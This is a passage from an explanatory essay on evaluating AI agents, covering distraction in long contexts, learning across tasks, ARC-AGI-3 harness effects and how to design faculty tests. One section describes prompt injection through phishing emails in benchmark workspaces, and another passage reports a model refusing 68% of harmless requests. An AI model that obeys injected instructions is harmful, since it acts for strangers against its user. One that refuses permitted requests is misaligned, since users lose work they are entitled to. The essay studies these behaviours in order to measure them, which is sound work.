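The transformer's own attention mechanism gives one reason why this could hurt. Suppose one relevant token has a score 8 points higher than each of n irrelevant tokens. Its weight is then

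e⁸ / (e⁸ + n).

With 1,000 irrelevant tokens, the relevant one gets 75% of the weight. With 10,000 it gets 23%, and with 100,000 only 3%. To keep 75% among 100,000 irrelevant tokens, its lead would have to grow from 8 to about 12.6. Real models run many such mechanisms at once and can learn to produce sharper scores, so these figures don't predict how fast they get worse. But they suggest why a model that can accept a very long context may not use all of it equally well.

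A test of this effect should keep the needed facts the same and vary the amount of other text, how closely that text resembles the facts, and where the facts appear. A current price is easier to pick out among 2,000 pages of poetry than among 2,000 pages of old price lists. If the evaluator changes only the length, a drop in the score could come from either distraction or length.

More context can also bring no benefit, even without obvious harm, as when Ning and colleagues gave Qwen the full phone log. Developers can often avoid the problem by having the agent search for what it needs. In *Gaia2*, for example, the phones hold 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of content, and the agent looks things up through the apps. But the agent then has to know what to search for. It would be unlikely to search for an email from the auditors if it had no reason to expect one.

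### Distraction and attack

Some of the clutter in ShellBench is meant to trick the agent, including phishing emails and malicious instructions. The dinner workspace, for example, contains a suspicious voucher email, and the agent should not recommend entering payment details in response to it. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

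Attacks differ from ordinary distractions because the right response may be to notice them and warn the user. They also test different abilities. An agent has to recognise that a stranger has no authority to give it orders, and it has to be disposed not to obey. Suppose three kinds of email could arrive while the agent is archiving invoices:

| Email | Right response | Agent that ignores all email | Agent that obeys all email |
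|---|---|---|---|
| A newsletter with a special offer | Carry on | Right | Wrong |
| The auditors need the 2019 invoices | Leave those invoices where they are | Wrong | Right |
| A stranger asks for copies of the invoices | Send nothing and tell the manager | Half right | Wrong |

An agent that ignores all email never falls for a prompt injection attack sent by email, so a test that counted only successful attacks would give it a perfect score despite its poor attention. AgentDojo, a prompt injection test that Koc and colleagues describe, also records whether agents complete their ordinary tasks. This helps to catch such an agent if the tasks depend on reading the same kind of material.

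Improving attention could make an agent easier to attack. When Engländer and colleagues prompted agents to investigate every file they discovered, the agents used more of the planted solutions. The same prompt would make an agent more likely to open a malicious file in its workspace, so a developer who adopts such a prompt should test again for prompt injection.

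## Does an agent learn while it works?

Suppose the agent that archives a firm's invoices has to register each one in an accounting system, and the system rejects the date 03/04/2026. The agent tries two other formats and finds that 2026-04-03 works. If it uses that format for the rest of the batch, it has learned something from experience. Whether it still does so next week depends on where the lesson ended up:

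- In the context. The rejected and accepted dates are both in the text the model reads before each step, so it can follow the pattern without any lasting change. The lesson is gone once the session ends or the harness cuts old text to make room.
- In saved notes. The agent writes the rule to a file, and the harness loads the file in later sessions.
- In the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer trains the model on records of such runs, and the new version uses the right format without a note.

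*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of the same name, describes the lasting changes with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights and s for everything the harness has saved. The new experience is e, such as an error message or a client's correction, and U is the procedure that turns e into changes to θ or s. Developers usually keep the weights fixed while an agent is in use, so only s changes. Two products that share a model can learn at quite different rates because one has a better procedure for choosing what to save and when to read it back.

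### Learning and remembering

An evaluator can test whether an agent learned the date rule and whether it remembers it by giving it a different form in the same accounting system, once straight after the correction and once in a new session. An agent that gets the date wrong straight away probably never learned the rule. If it gets the date right at first but wrong in the new session, it learned the rule but didn't retain it. The evaluator can then put a correct note in the agent's context and repeat the test. An agent that still uses the wrong format has trouble using what it reads, and a better memory wouldn't fix that.

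The form has to be different because an agent could resubmit the same invoice by copying the date that worked, which would show only that it can store a string.

### Why most benchmarks can't detect learning

In most agent benchmarks, the evaluation software clears the agent's context and restores the environment before every task, then averages the scores. This reset keeps the order of the tasks from affecting the result, lets anyone rerun a single task, and keeps one attempt from influencing the next, as estimates such as pass^k assume. But it also means the benchmark can't measure whether the agent would improve with practice.

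Resets can even make a benchmark rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose one agent's success rate on a series of related tasks stays at 50%, while another, if it can keep its notes, improves steadily from 40% on the first task to 70% on the tenth. The second agent then averages 55% over the ten tasks and is 20 points ahead by the tenth. With resets, it stays near 40% and ranks below the first.

Memory tests don't necessarily measure whether an agent learns while it works. *Continual Learning Exam* points out that LoCoMo, a well-known memory benchmark, has models answer questions about past conversations but doesn't check whether their later work improves. In WildClawBench, which tests personal assistants, files and app data persist during a long job, but an agent can use them without becoming more capable.

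An agent's score may rise over a sequence of tasks because the later tasks are easier, even if the agent has learned nothing. To test for learning, the evaluator needs to run the same sequence twice, once normally and once with the agent's notes and context wiped between tasks.

| | Success on the first task | Success on the tenth task | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory kept | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
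| Memory wiped between tasks | 40% | 45% | +5 points |

Five points of the rise also occur without memory, so they must come from something else, such as easier tasks. The other 25 are due to learning. If these figures come from 100 sequences in each condition, the difference on the tenth task has a margin of error of about 13 points. With only ten sequences, the margin would be about 42 points, too wide to conclude anything.

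A third run, in which the agent carries notes of the same length from an unrelated job, can show whether irrelevant notes hurt performance. If the agent succeeds on the tenth task 38% of the time with those notes and 45% with none, the notes lower its success rate by 7 percentage points.

Researchers use several measures of what an agent does with its experience. In the table, the agent registers ten supplier invoices and then moves on to credit notes.

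| Measure | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning curve | Success against the number of related tasks done so far | Success on supplier invoices rises from 40% to 70% |
| Transfer | Success on a new kind of task, with and without the earlier experience | Success on credit notes is 42% with it and 30% without, a gain of 12 points |
| Retention | The share of a gain that remains later | After the credit notes, success on supplier invoices is 61%, so 21 of the 30 points remain (70%) |
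| Interference | The loss that comes from learning something else | An agent that skipped the credit notes still scores 69%, so they cost 8 points |

### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known test of learning in agents is a set of video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 of them, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can use at most five keys, undo a move and click on a cell. It isn't told the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. An easy first level introduces each game, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. *VISTA* (2026) notes that a player has to carry what it has inferred from one level to the next while it keeps adapting.

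A program that tries everything can find a solution by chance without learning much. A small preview of the benchmark in 2025 allowed programs up to 96,000 steps per game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). Programs were ranked by levels completed, and the number of actions was used only to break ties. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* gives the winner's score as 12.58%.

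The 2026 version scores efficiency. If a level takes people h actions and the agent a actions, the agent earns

(h/a)²,

up to a maximum of 115%. An agent that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%. ARC Prize stops the run at five times the human figure, where a finished level would be worth 4%, and an unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. An agent that matches people on the first four levels and never solves the fifth therefore scores 10/15, or 67%. One that solves all five but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%.

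The human figure is stricter than it sounds because it leaves out people who give up. Ten members of the public try each game, and h is the median number of actions among those who finish the level, rounded towards the slower player. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games because at least two of the ten testers finished every level of each one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

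The official scores come from 55 games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished. At the benchmark's launch in March 2026, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% in July, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in the standard setup. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard setup with 81.2% in the results ARC Prize released in December.

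| Model | Month (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The last figure for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the setup, but it is almost certainly the adapted one.

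### How much of the score belongs to the harness?

The standard setup gives every model the same short prompt and carries forward only the model's visible replies. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

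This comparison is close to the wiped-memory control, because the model and the games stayed the same and only the information kept between moves changed. But the wipe was partial, since the official harness still kept recent moves and the model's brief notes. OpenAI also doesn't report a separate score for each setting, so either one could account for most of the gain.

GPT-6 Astra's results show the same pattern. In the adapted setup it scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, even with reasoning turned off. In the standard setup its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% and, oddly, was higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). Perhaps a model with reasoning turned off works through more of the problem in its reply, which the harness keeps.

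The adapted setup doesn't give the model any of a game's rules, so scores near 100% on unpublished games are strong evidence that the best models can learn unfamiliar rules from fairly little experience. In that setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human figure on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

The standard setup also tests whether a model writes down what it will need later. A model that works out a rule but leaves it out of its notes may lose it by the next move. Astra developed a shorthand for its notes, and in one game it recorded a plan as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, where 8 and 10 stand for coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should manage with its own notes, while OpenAI wants evaluators to use the settings in its products. Both seem right for different purposes, since the standard setup is fairer for comparing developers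 and the product settings are a better guide to what a user will get.

Some harnesses add much more than memory. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from a team at Duke raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the record of play, and use it to plan. This raised the models' score to about 99% on the public games. That figure is somewhat inflated, because when a model scored below 80 on a game, the team reran the game with a second model and kept the better result. The weights never changed, so most of the gain came from the procedure for learning. In September, GPT-6 Astra did as well on the unpublished games with only the adapted setup.

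Saved notes can also help a smaller model perform well. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran a compressed open-weight model on a single graphics card. The model tested ideas about a game in short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts that persisted beyond its context window. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes this result to many design and training choices together, not to the notes alone.

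### What a perfect score leaves open

Some of the improvement may have happened before the games began. Developers can generate thousands of similar puzzles and train a model on them, which makes the test more familiar. ARC Prize believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. For example, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right number for each colour in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned which numbers stood for which colours. ARC Prize designed the unpublished games in ARC-AGI-3 to be unlike the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but can't rule it out.

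The ARC-AGI-3 score also combines the ability to discover the rules with the ability to plan moves once they are known. *DiG-bench* (2026), another set of games with hidden rules, compares a model's progress with and without the rules. If an agent clears 80% of levels when it knows the rules and 50% when it doesn't, failure to discover the rules accounts for 30 points of its losses and poor planning for the other 20. The same comparison on ARC-AGI-3 would show how much each contributes to a low score.

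Nothing an agent learns in an ARC-AGI-3 game helps it after the game ends. The benchmark doesn't test whether an agent retains what it learned between sessions or accepts a correction from a colleague. ARC Prize itself notes that the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most work.

### Five assignments in a row

*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to a job. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 occupations. Each task is a series of five assignments in the same role, and an agent must pass one to unlock the next. Later assignments draw on earlier experience: how a tool works, which approaches failed, what the user prefers, the conventions of the profession, and files the agent has already produced. Another agent marks the work against a rubric with about 27 criteria per assignment.

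The model's weights stay fixed, but the harness keeps notes and skills from one task to the next. The best of 17 combinations of harness and model, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments and finished 23.3% of the ladders. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of the assignments.

These figures make the agents look worse at each assignment than they are, because one failure forfeits the rest of the ladder. Opus 5 passed 286 assignments and finished 28 ladders, failing once on each of the other 92, so it passed 76% of the 378 assignments it reached. With a constant 76% chance of passing each one, it would have finished about 25% of the ladders, close to the actual 23%. Its chance of passing therefore seems to have stayed roughly level from the first assignment to the last. This means it learned little, unless the later assignments are much harder, in which case the level pass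 rate could hide a good deal of learning.

The benchmark also compares agents that submit each assignment once with agents that get the marker's comments after a failure and can try again. Comments and a second try raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Some of that gain would probably have come from a second try without comments. An agent can also use comments to correct one report without doing any better on the next.

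An evaluator could measure learning directly, because the software can start an agent partway up a ladder of assignments with the files it needs. The evaluator could compare an agent that worked up to the fourth assignment with one that starts there. If both have the same files, any advantage for the first agent should come from experience.

### When memory makes an agent worse

Saved experience can mislead an agent. Suppose the accounting system was down when the agent tried the correct date format, and the agent noted that the format doesn't work. Every later session would start with that mistake. If a correct note raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 30, keeping notes helps on average only when more than 60% of them are correct, because 20 × 0.6 = 30 × 0.4. Calibration also helps, because an agent that knows which of its conclusions are shaky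 can leave them out or mark them as doubtful.

An accurate record can also do harm when an agent relies on it too much, as Qwen may have done with Jordan Avery's phone history.

Changing the weights is riskier, because the agent uses the same weights for every task. Training a neural network on new material can overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, which *Continual Learning Exam* traces to research from 1989. Notes in separate files don't overwrite each other this way, though an agent can still load the wrong one.

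*PATH-Bench* (2026) aims to test both the helpful and harmful effects of experience. It takes 120 tasks from each of two public benchmarks, leaving out those that strong models already solve, since an agent near 100% has no room to improve. It then shows a model one task as a worked example and measures how much this changes the model's result on another. The effect can depend on which task comes first, so 120 tasks give 14,280 ordered pairs. The software uses these measurements to build sequences meant to make earlier tasks help with later ones or to put older skills at risk.

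This takes much less computation than running an agent through every possible sequence, but it only estimates what the agent will do. A worked example contains a full solution, whereas an agent's notes may omit the useful part or contain the wrong lesson.

The winner of the June 2026 round of the ARC-AGI-3 competition continually discarded its oldest messages, yet it finished ahead of two systems that kept running notes on what they had learned (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*, 2026). The winner also used a different model and could write and run code, so the result doesn't show that the notes held the other systems back. Testing that would require running each system with and without notes.

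## How do you build a test for one of these faculties?

To test metacognition, attention or social cognition, a builder can make two versions of each task that differ only in whether they call for the faculty, then compare what the agent does in each. This is similar to the test of learning that wipes an agent's notes between tasks and changes nothing else. Most of the effort goes into ruling out other explanations for any difference in the agent's behavior.

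In DeepMind's larger-scale protocol, Burnell and colleagues propose giving a system and people the same broad set of tasks for each faculty. They would then draw up a "cognitive profile" showing what share of people the system outperforms on each faculty. They also want the tasks to vary in difficulty and format, because a quirk of one format can by itself raise or lower a score. The protocol describes a finished set of tests well, but it doesn't explain how to build a single test.

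### Name one behaviour and list the other explanations

"Metacognition" is too broad to test directly, so a test needs to define a specific behavior. Suppose an agent enters invoices in the accounts of a firm with three offices, each with its own budget. A builder could test whether the agent asks which office an invoice belongs to when it can't find out for itself, and carries on without asking when it can. If two people who read that definition disagree about whether the agent should ask in a particular task, the definition is too vague.

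An agent that doesn't ask for missing information may not have noticed the gap, which would be a failure of monitoring. But other explanations are possible, and each needs its own check.

| Other explanation | How to check |
|---|---|
| It noticed the gap but tends to carry on anyway | Add an instruction to ask about anything unclear |
| It didn't know how to ask | Include a task that tells it to ask a particular question |
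| It found the office somewhere else | Search the workspace and the trajectory for the answer |
| It had good reason to guess | Have people estimate how likely each office is |
| It couldn't enter invoices at all | Run the same task with the office named |

The builder should write this list before running the test, because people can explain almost any result afterwards. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests for language models, goes further by pre-registering five of its six tasks, that is, publicly recording the plan in advance. Each task also has conditions meant to separate real competence from shortcuts. For example, the learning task uses made-up words, and its eight conditions range from simple recall to deliberately misleading alternatives.

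### Change one thing at a time

Upreti and colleagues give the most systematic plan for making matched versions of a task. They change one thing in a base task, keep the rest fixed, and attribute any difference in behaviour to that change. They propose a different kind of change for each of their five criteria.

| Criterion | Change to the task | What to score |
|---|---|---|
| Context sensitivity | Edit something relevant, or something irrelevant | Whether behaviour changes after relevant edits and stays the same after irrelevant ones |
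| Temporal continuity | Insert a fact that conflicts with later information, or put more steps between a fact and its use | Recall and consistency as the distance grows |
| Multimodal coordination | Take away tools or types of input | How much better the agent does with all of them than with the best single one |
| Adaptive interaction | Put different kinds of error into tool results | How often the agent replaces a failed approach with a different one |
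| Metacognitive monitoring | Vary the difficulty, include unsolvable tasks and ask for predictions | Calibration, and whether effort follows estimated difficulty |

Upreti and colleagues haven't run their proposed test on any agent, so they haven't tested their central hypothesis that agents with equal task scores will have different profiles and fail differently in use. They expect the cost to stay low because each base task needs only one run per change, but one run is probably too few given how much agents vary from run to run.

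Their distinction between relevant and irrelevant edits is useful for the invoice test. An agent might ask more often just because a request looks shorter. To check, the builder can add a third version that names the office but leaves out the supplier's phone number, which the agent doesn't need. Suppose the agent asks in 20% of complete tasks, 60% of those without the office and 35% of those without the phone number. Leaving out the office then raises the rate by 40 points, of which 15 come from missing detail of any kind and 25 from recognising that the office matters.

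*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on matched versions of problems from a graduate economics exam. When not asked to explain their answers, the models got 55.2% of the ordinary versions right and 43.6% of the versions with a red herring. Their answers were about equally stable across repeated attempts in both conditions, so the red herring seems to have led them to repeat wrong answers more often rather than vary their answers more.

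The prompt can also give away what to look for. Mazaheri and Mazaheri showed eight models 400 short trajectories and asked what, if anything, had gone wrong in each. In one condition the prompt listed the nine possible labels, and in the other the models had to describe the problem in their own words. Removing the list lowered accuracy by 14 to 40 percentage points, from a range of 0.69 to 0.95 across models to a range of 0.54 to 0.62.

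A real agent doesn't get a list of the ways its work might be going wrong, so the version without labels is closer to the ability that matters. But the size of the drop is uncertain. Software had to match each free description to one of the nine labels, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri estimate that 3–5% of the matches were wrong, though they didn't measure this. Claude Opus 4.7 also wrote every item and every correct answer, and no human-checked subset exists. A model could therefore be marked wrong for describing an error sensibly but differently from Opus.

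### Prove that the task is solvable

If an agent enters 92 of 100 invoices correctly when the request names the office, it can clearly do the rest of the job. If it enters only 50 correctly, we can't learn much about its ability to ask for missing information from a failure when the request omits the office. HiL-Bench includes a check with full information for the same purpose.

Testing a task on people can also show whether it is solvable, but their success doesn't prove that the task is sound. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of short questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture with no steam rising from them. The researchers started with 315 families of questions, each with a main question and close variants. They dropped 64 families because fewer than three out of four people got the main question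 right. They then audited the other 251 and dropped 115 more for faults such as ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and variants that had changed the task.

Nearly half of the families that people could solve still had faults. A builder who skipped the audit would have counted many of those faults as model failures.

### Score both kinds of error

Suppose the invoice test has 100 tasks, each in a complete and an incomplete version. The agent asks a question in 60% of the incomplete versions, so it misses 40% of the gaps. It also asks a question in 20% of the complete versions, where none is needed.

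The difference between the two rates is 40 points. If all 200 runs are independent, its standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) ≈ 0.063,

which gives a 95% margin of about 12 points either way. The agent almost certainly responds to the missing fact, but the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 28 to 52 points.

The builder should report both rates as well as the difference. An agent that asks in 95% of incomplete tasks and 55% of complete ones also has a difference of 40 points, but it would miss far fewer gaps and be far more tiresome to work with. Combined scores such as Ask-F1 also hide the two separate rates.

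High accuracy can hide a strong tendency towards one kind of error. In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.95 on both choosing the right control decision and diagnosing trajectories, but it refused 68% of the harmless requests in the security tasks.

### What pairing and repeated runs change

The complete and incomplete versions describe the same 100 invoices, so the results come in pairs. Without pairing, the incomplete tasks might happen to be harder or more confusing, and the agent might ask about them for that reason. Pairing removes this problem. It can also narrow the margin of error, depending on how the pairs turn out. Here is one possibility:

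| | Asks about the complete version | Doesn't ask about it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the incomplete version | 16 | 44 | 60 |
| Doesn't ask about it | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Only the 48 tasks where the agent behaved differently contribute to the difference. Let b be the 44 where it asked only about the incomplete version, c the 4 where it asked only about the complete one, and n the number of tasks. The standard error is then

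√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(48 − 16) / 100 ≈ 0.057,

so the margin is about 11 points. If the agent had asked about all 20 of the same tasks in both versions, the margin would be just under 10. If none had overlapped, it would be nearly 16. Pairing therefore gives a more precise result only when the agent tends to ask about the same tasks in both versions, as it might when some invoices are confusing anyway.

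Repeating each run reduces the part of the uncertainty that comes from the agent's own variability. Let W be the variance from run to run, B the variance in the true difference from task to task, and r the number of runs of each version. The margin is

1.96 × √((B + W/r) / n).

In the table above, B and W together come to 0.32. Suppose that B is 0.12 and W is 0.20.

| Design | Margin of error |
|---|---|
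| 100 tasks, one run of each version | 11 points |
| 100 tasks, five runs of each version | 8 points |
| 100 tasks, unlimited runs | 7 points |
| 500 tasks, one run of each version | 5 points |

Five runs of 100 tasks use as much computation as one run of 500, but they give a less precise estimate of how the agent would do on other tasks of this kind. People often make the mistake of counting the repeated runs as separate tasks, which would give a margin of error of 5 points when the real one is 8. However, writing 400 more good tasks is much more work than rerunning the same 100.

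### Compare the agent with people

Without a human baseline, it is hard to tell whether an agent that asks in 60% of incomplete tasks is doing poorly. If people ask in 90% of those tasks and 10% of the complete ones, the agent does worse than people on both kinds of task. If people ask in only 65% of the incomplete tasks, some gaps may be very hard to see, or may have an obvious default that the test's builder overlooked.

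Burnell and colleagues want the people taking the test to have the same instructions, response format and tools as the system. They suggest a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system above the median on all ten faculties would then match at least half of those people on each one. Placing a system precisely within the human range takes many participants. For an agent at the median, the margin of error is about 10 percentile points either way with 100 people and about 22 with 20.

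*Humanity's First Exam* shows both careful practice and its limits. Four people answered each main question, and none of them had written or reviewed it. They could use pen and paper but not a calculator or a search engine, which matched the models' lack of tools. They answered 80.3% of the original 315 questions correctly, and 90.8% of the 136 that remained.

The higher figure is probably a little too high, because Kelly and colleagues used the same answers to decide which questions to keep. Even so, the top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, which made them more accurate than the average person on questions chosen because people find them easy. People did best on questions about images and worst on maths, symbols and logic, while the models did the reverse.

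People's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so a single attempt doesn't show whether a mistake is a slip or a stable misunderstanding. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave 70 people everyday reasoning questions and later repeated the ones each person had got wrong. Their answers were moderately consistent, so at least some of the mistakes weren't random.

Perfect consistency isn't always the right standard either. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well models stand in for survey respondents, found that people gave the same answer across paraphrases about 85% of the time on one set of questions, while eight of the nine models did so 100% of the time. That consistency would be useful in an accounting agent, but it would make a simulated customer less realistic.

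### Repeat the runs and vary the wording

Kelly and colleagues then measured how consistently models got their easy questions right. The final test has 136 families of four questions, and each model answered every question six times. A family's score is the chance that 16 answers, four to each question, are all correct, calculated as the product of the four questions' pass^4 scores.

This standard is so severe that a model that gets 23 of the 24 answers in a family right scores only one third for it, because C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15. The top five models, which had scored 96% to 98% on a single try, averaged 85.8% on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind when both had to be consistent.

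Part of that drop comes from small error rates compounding, so that part doesn't reveal a separate weakness. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes. Trying again might help with the questions it sometimes gets right, if the agent can tell which answer is correct, but it won't help with the ones it always gets wrong.

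Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had an error in only one of the four questions. A test with a single wording would have missed many of these errors. But the variants were not always equally hard. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, even though reviewers had checked its logic and answer. The invoice test should therefore use each wording in both the complete and incomplete versions, so that an awkward sentence isn't mistaken for an effect of the missing fact.

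A model that fails a question in *Humanity's First Exam* doesn't necessarily lack attention, even if the question is about counting mugs. A language model sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% of them to visual perception. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its consistency score fell by 42.4 points on maths and symbolic tasks but by only 3.1 on vision. This suggests that most of the visual errors come from how the model takes in the image and have less to do with how long it reasons. Safety refusals also accounted for 4.4 points of Opus 5.5's shortfall, which is another reason to list rival explanations for a low score.

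### Keep some tasks private and check them against real use

Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private. They released whole families of variants, which is sensible because a published question could reveal the answer to a private variant. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, the public ones were probably in its training data.

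Keeping questions private is hard because an evaluator usually has to send them to a company's servers to test its model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to make results on private benchmarks easier to trust.

A well-built test can still mislead about how an agent will behave in use. In the invoice test, half of the requests are incomplete, and 60 of the agent's 80 questions (75%) are justified. At a firm where only one request in ten is incomplete, an agent that questioned each kind of request at the same rate would see that share fall to 25%, because far more of the requests it handled would be complete. An agent watching a busy inbox reacts mostly to irrelevant messages for the same reason.

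The builder should also have reviewers read a sample of real sessions and mark where a necessary fact was missing. If the agent asked for the missing fact in 60% of such cases in the test but 20% at the firm, the real gaps may be harder to notice, or the agent may have recognised the test. Upreti and colleagues recommend watching agents in deployment for slow drift and rare failures, which controlled changes can miss, though observation alone seldom shows the cause. Burnell and colleagues say that tests of faculties don't replace tests of the actual job.

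### What a public contest produced

In spring 2026, DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, invited the public to build tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. Entrants had a month, which is not much time for the steps above, especially collecting human baselines.

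nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one of the grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test by Eros GenAI of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The article repeats complaints from an online forum that AI had written another winning entry. It is an opinion piece on a site about no-code software, and it neither names that entry nor identifies a fault in its tasks. AI-written text is a good reason to audit a benchmark's items, though it doesn't make the benchmark invalid.

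Turn Bench won a prize in the executive functions track. One of its two makers describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. They wanted games with simple rules and one clear winning strategy, so that a player's choices would indicate whether it had a particular ability. In the farm games, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. In the battle games, the player has to work out which creatures are strong against which, and in some versions these strengths reverse mid-game.

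In one farm game, Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then concluded "I must finish what I started" and kept building. A record of wins and losses would not have shown that the model noticed its mistake but didn't act on it, which is a failure of control rather than monitoring.

Five people tried the battle games and found them quite trivial. This suggests that the instructions make sense, but five people are too few for a strong human baseline. Even if all five had won every time, the share of people who can win might be as low as 55%, since at that rate five randomly chosen people would all be able to win about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). A larger problem, which the maker acknowledges, is that Turn Bench doesn't closely resemble real work and hasn't been shown to give stable results across different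 prompts and contexts.

Another entry in the same track handles difficulty well by varying the size of the problems. Lothian, in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, had models draw up staff rotas. Software generates each problem and computes the best possible answer, so each rota can be scored from 0 to 100 and the supply of new tasks is practically endless. The average score fell from 81.5 on small problems to 28.6 on large ones. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on the small problems, 97.7 to 88.1, but lost on the large ones, 31.2 to 47.6, so a test with only one size could have put either model ahead, depending on the size chosen. But the largest problems have 3,360 slots to fill, so some models may have struggled with the amount of output as well as the planning.

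### When developers train for the test

Once a test becomes well known, developers have a reason to train for it. The winning score on the private tasks in the annual ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, as Faisal reports. The 2025 round drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, according to ARC Prize. Because the tasks were private, the winners can't simply have memorised the answers, but they could still prepare for puzzles of the same kind. Systems have improved on such puzzles, but a high score is now weaker evidence that a system can handle kinds of puzzle that are new to it.

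The same could happen to the invoice test in several ways. An agent trained only on incomplete requests may learn to ask every time, in which case its rate of needless questions would rise sharply on the complete versions. An agent trained on both versions might learn that incomplete requests are a few words shorter. The version without the phone number would reveal this shortcut.

The agent might also learn to notice missing budgets and nothing else. To find out, the builder needs a second test of the same behaviour in a different form, such as travel requests with contradictory dates, that is kept out of training. If training raises the difference in asking rates from 40 to 85 points on invoices but only from 40 to 50 on travel, most of the gain is specific to invoices. If both rise to 85, the agent has probably learned something more general.

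Private tasks also become less useful over time, because developers see their scores and adjust their models. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) argues that evaluation therefore needs a steady supply of new tasks, and that public contests are a good source. DeepMind launched *Humanity's First Exam* with another contest. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, the contest lasts three weeks and has $50,000 for people who find tasks that leading models still fail.

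Choosing tasks because a model failed them creates a bias. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of failing each of 1,000 tasks at random. A builder who runs each task once and keeps the failures will have about 200 tasks, but the model would pass about 160 of them on another run. The builder should therefore choose tasks with one set of runs and score the model with a fresh one. Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that at least one model on their panel had failed, but 16 of the 18 models in their main results came out after they had finished collecting the questions, so this bias should affect those models less.

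## Do separate tests tell us anything that task scores do not?

A firm that wants to know how an agent will handle its invoices could test the agent on more invoices. Tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition take a lot of work to build, so they are worth building only if they show the firm something that ordinary task scores don't.

A separate test of a faculty such as attention would be most convincing if, among agents with the same task scores, those that did worse on it later failed more often in use. Psychologists call this added predictive power incremental validity.

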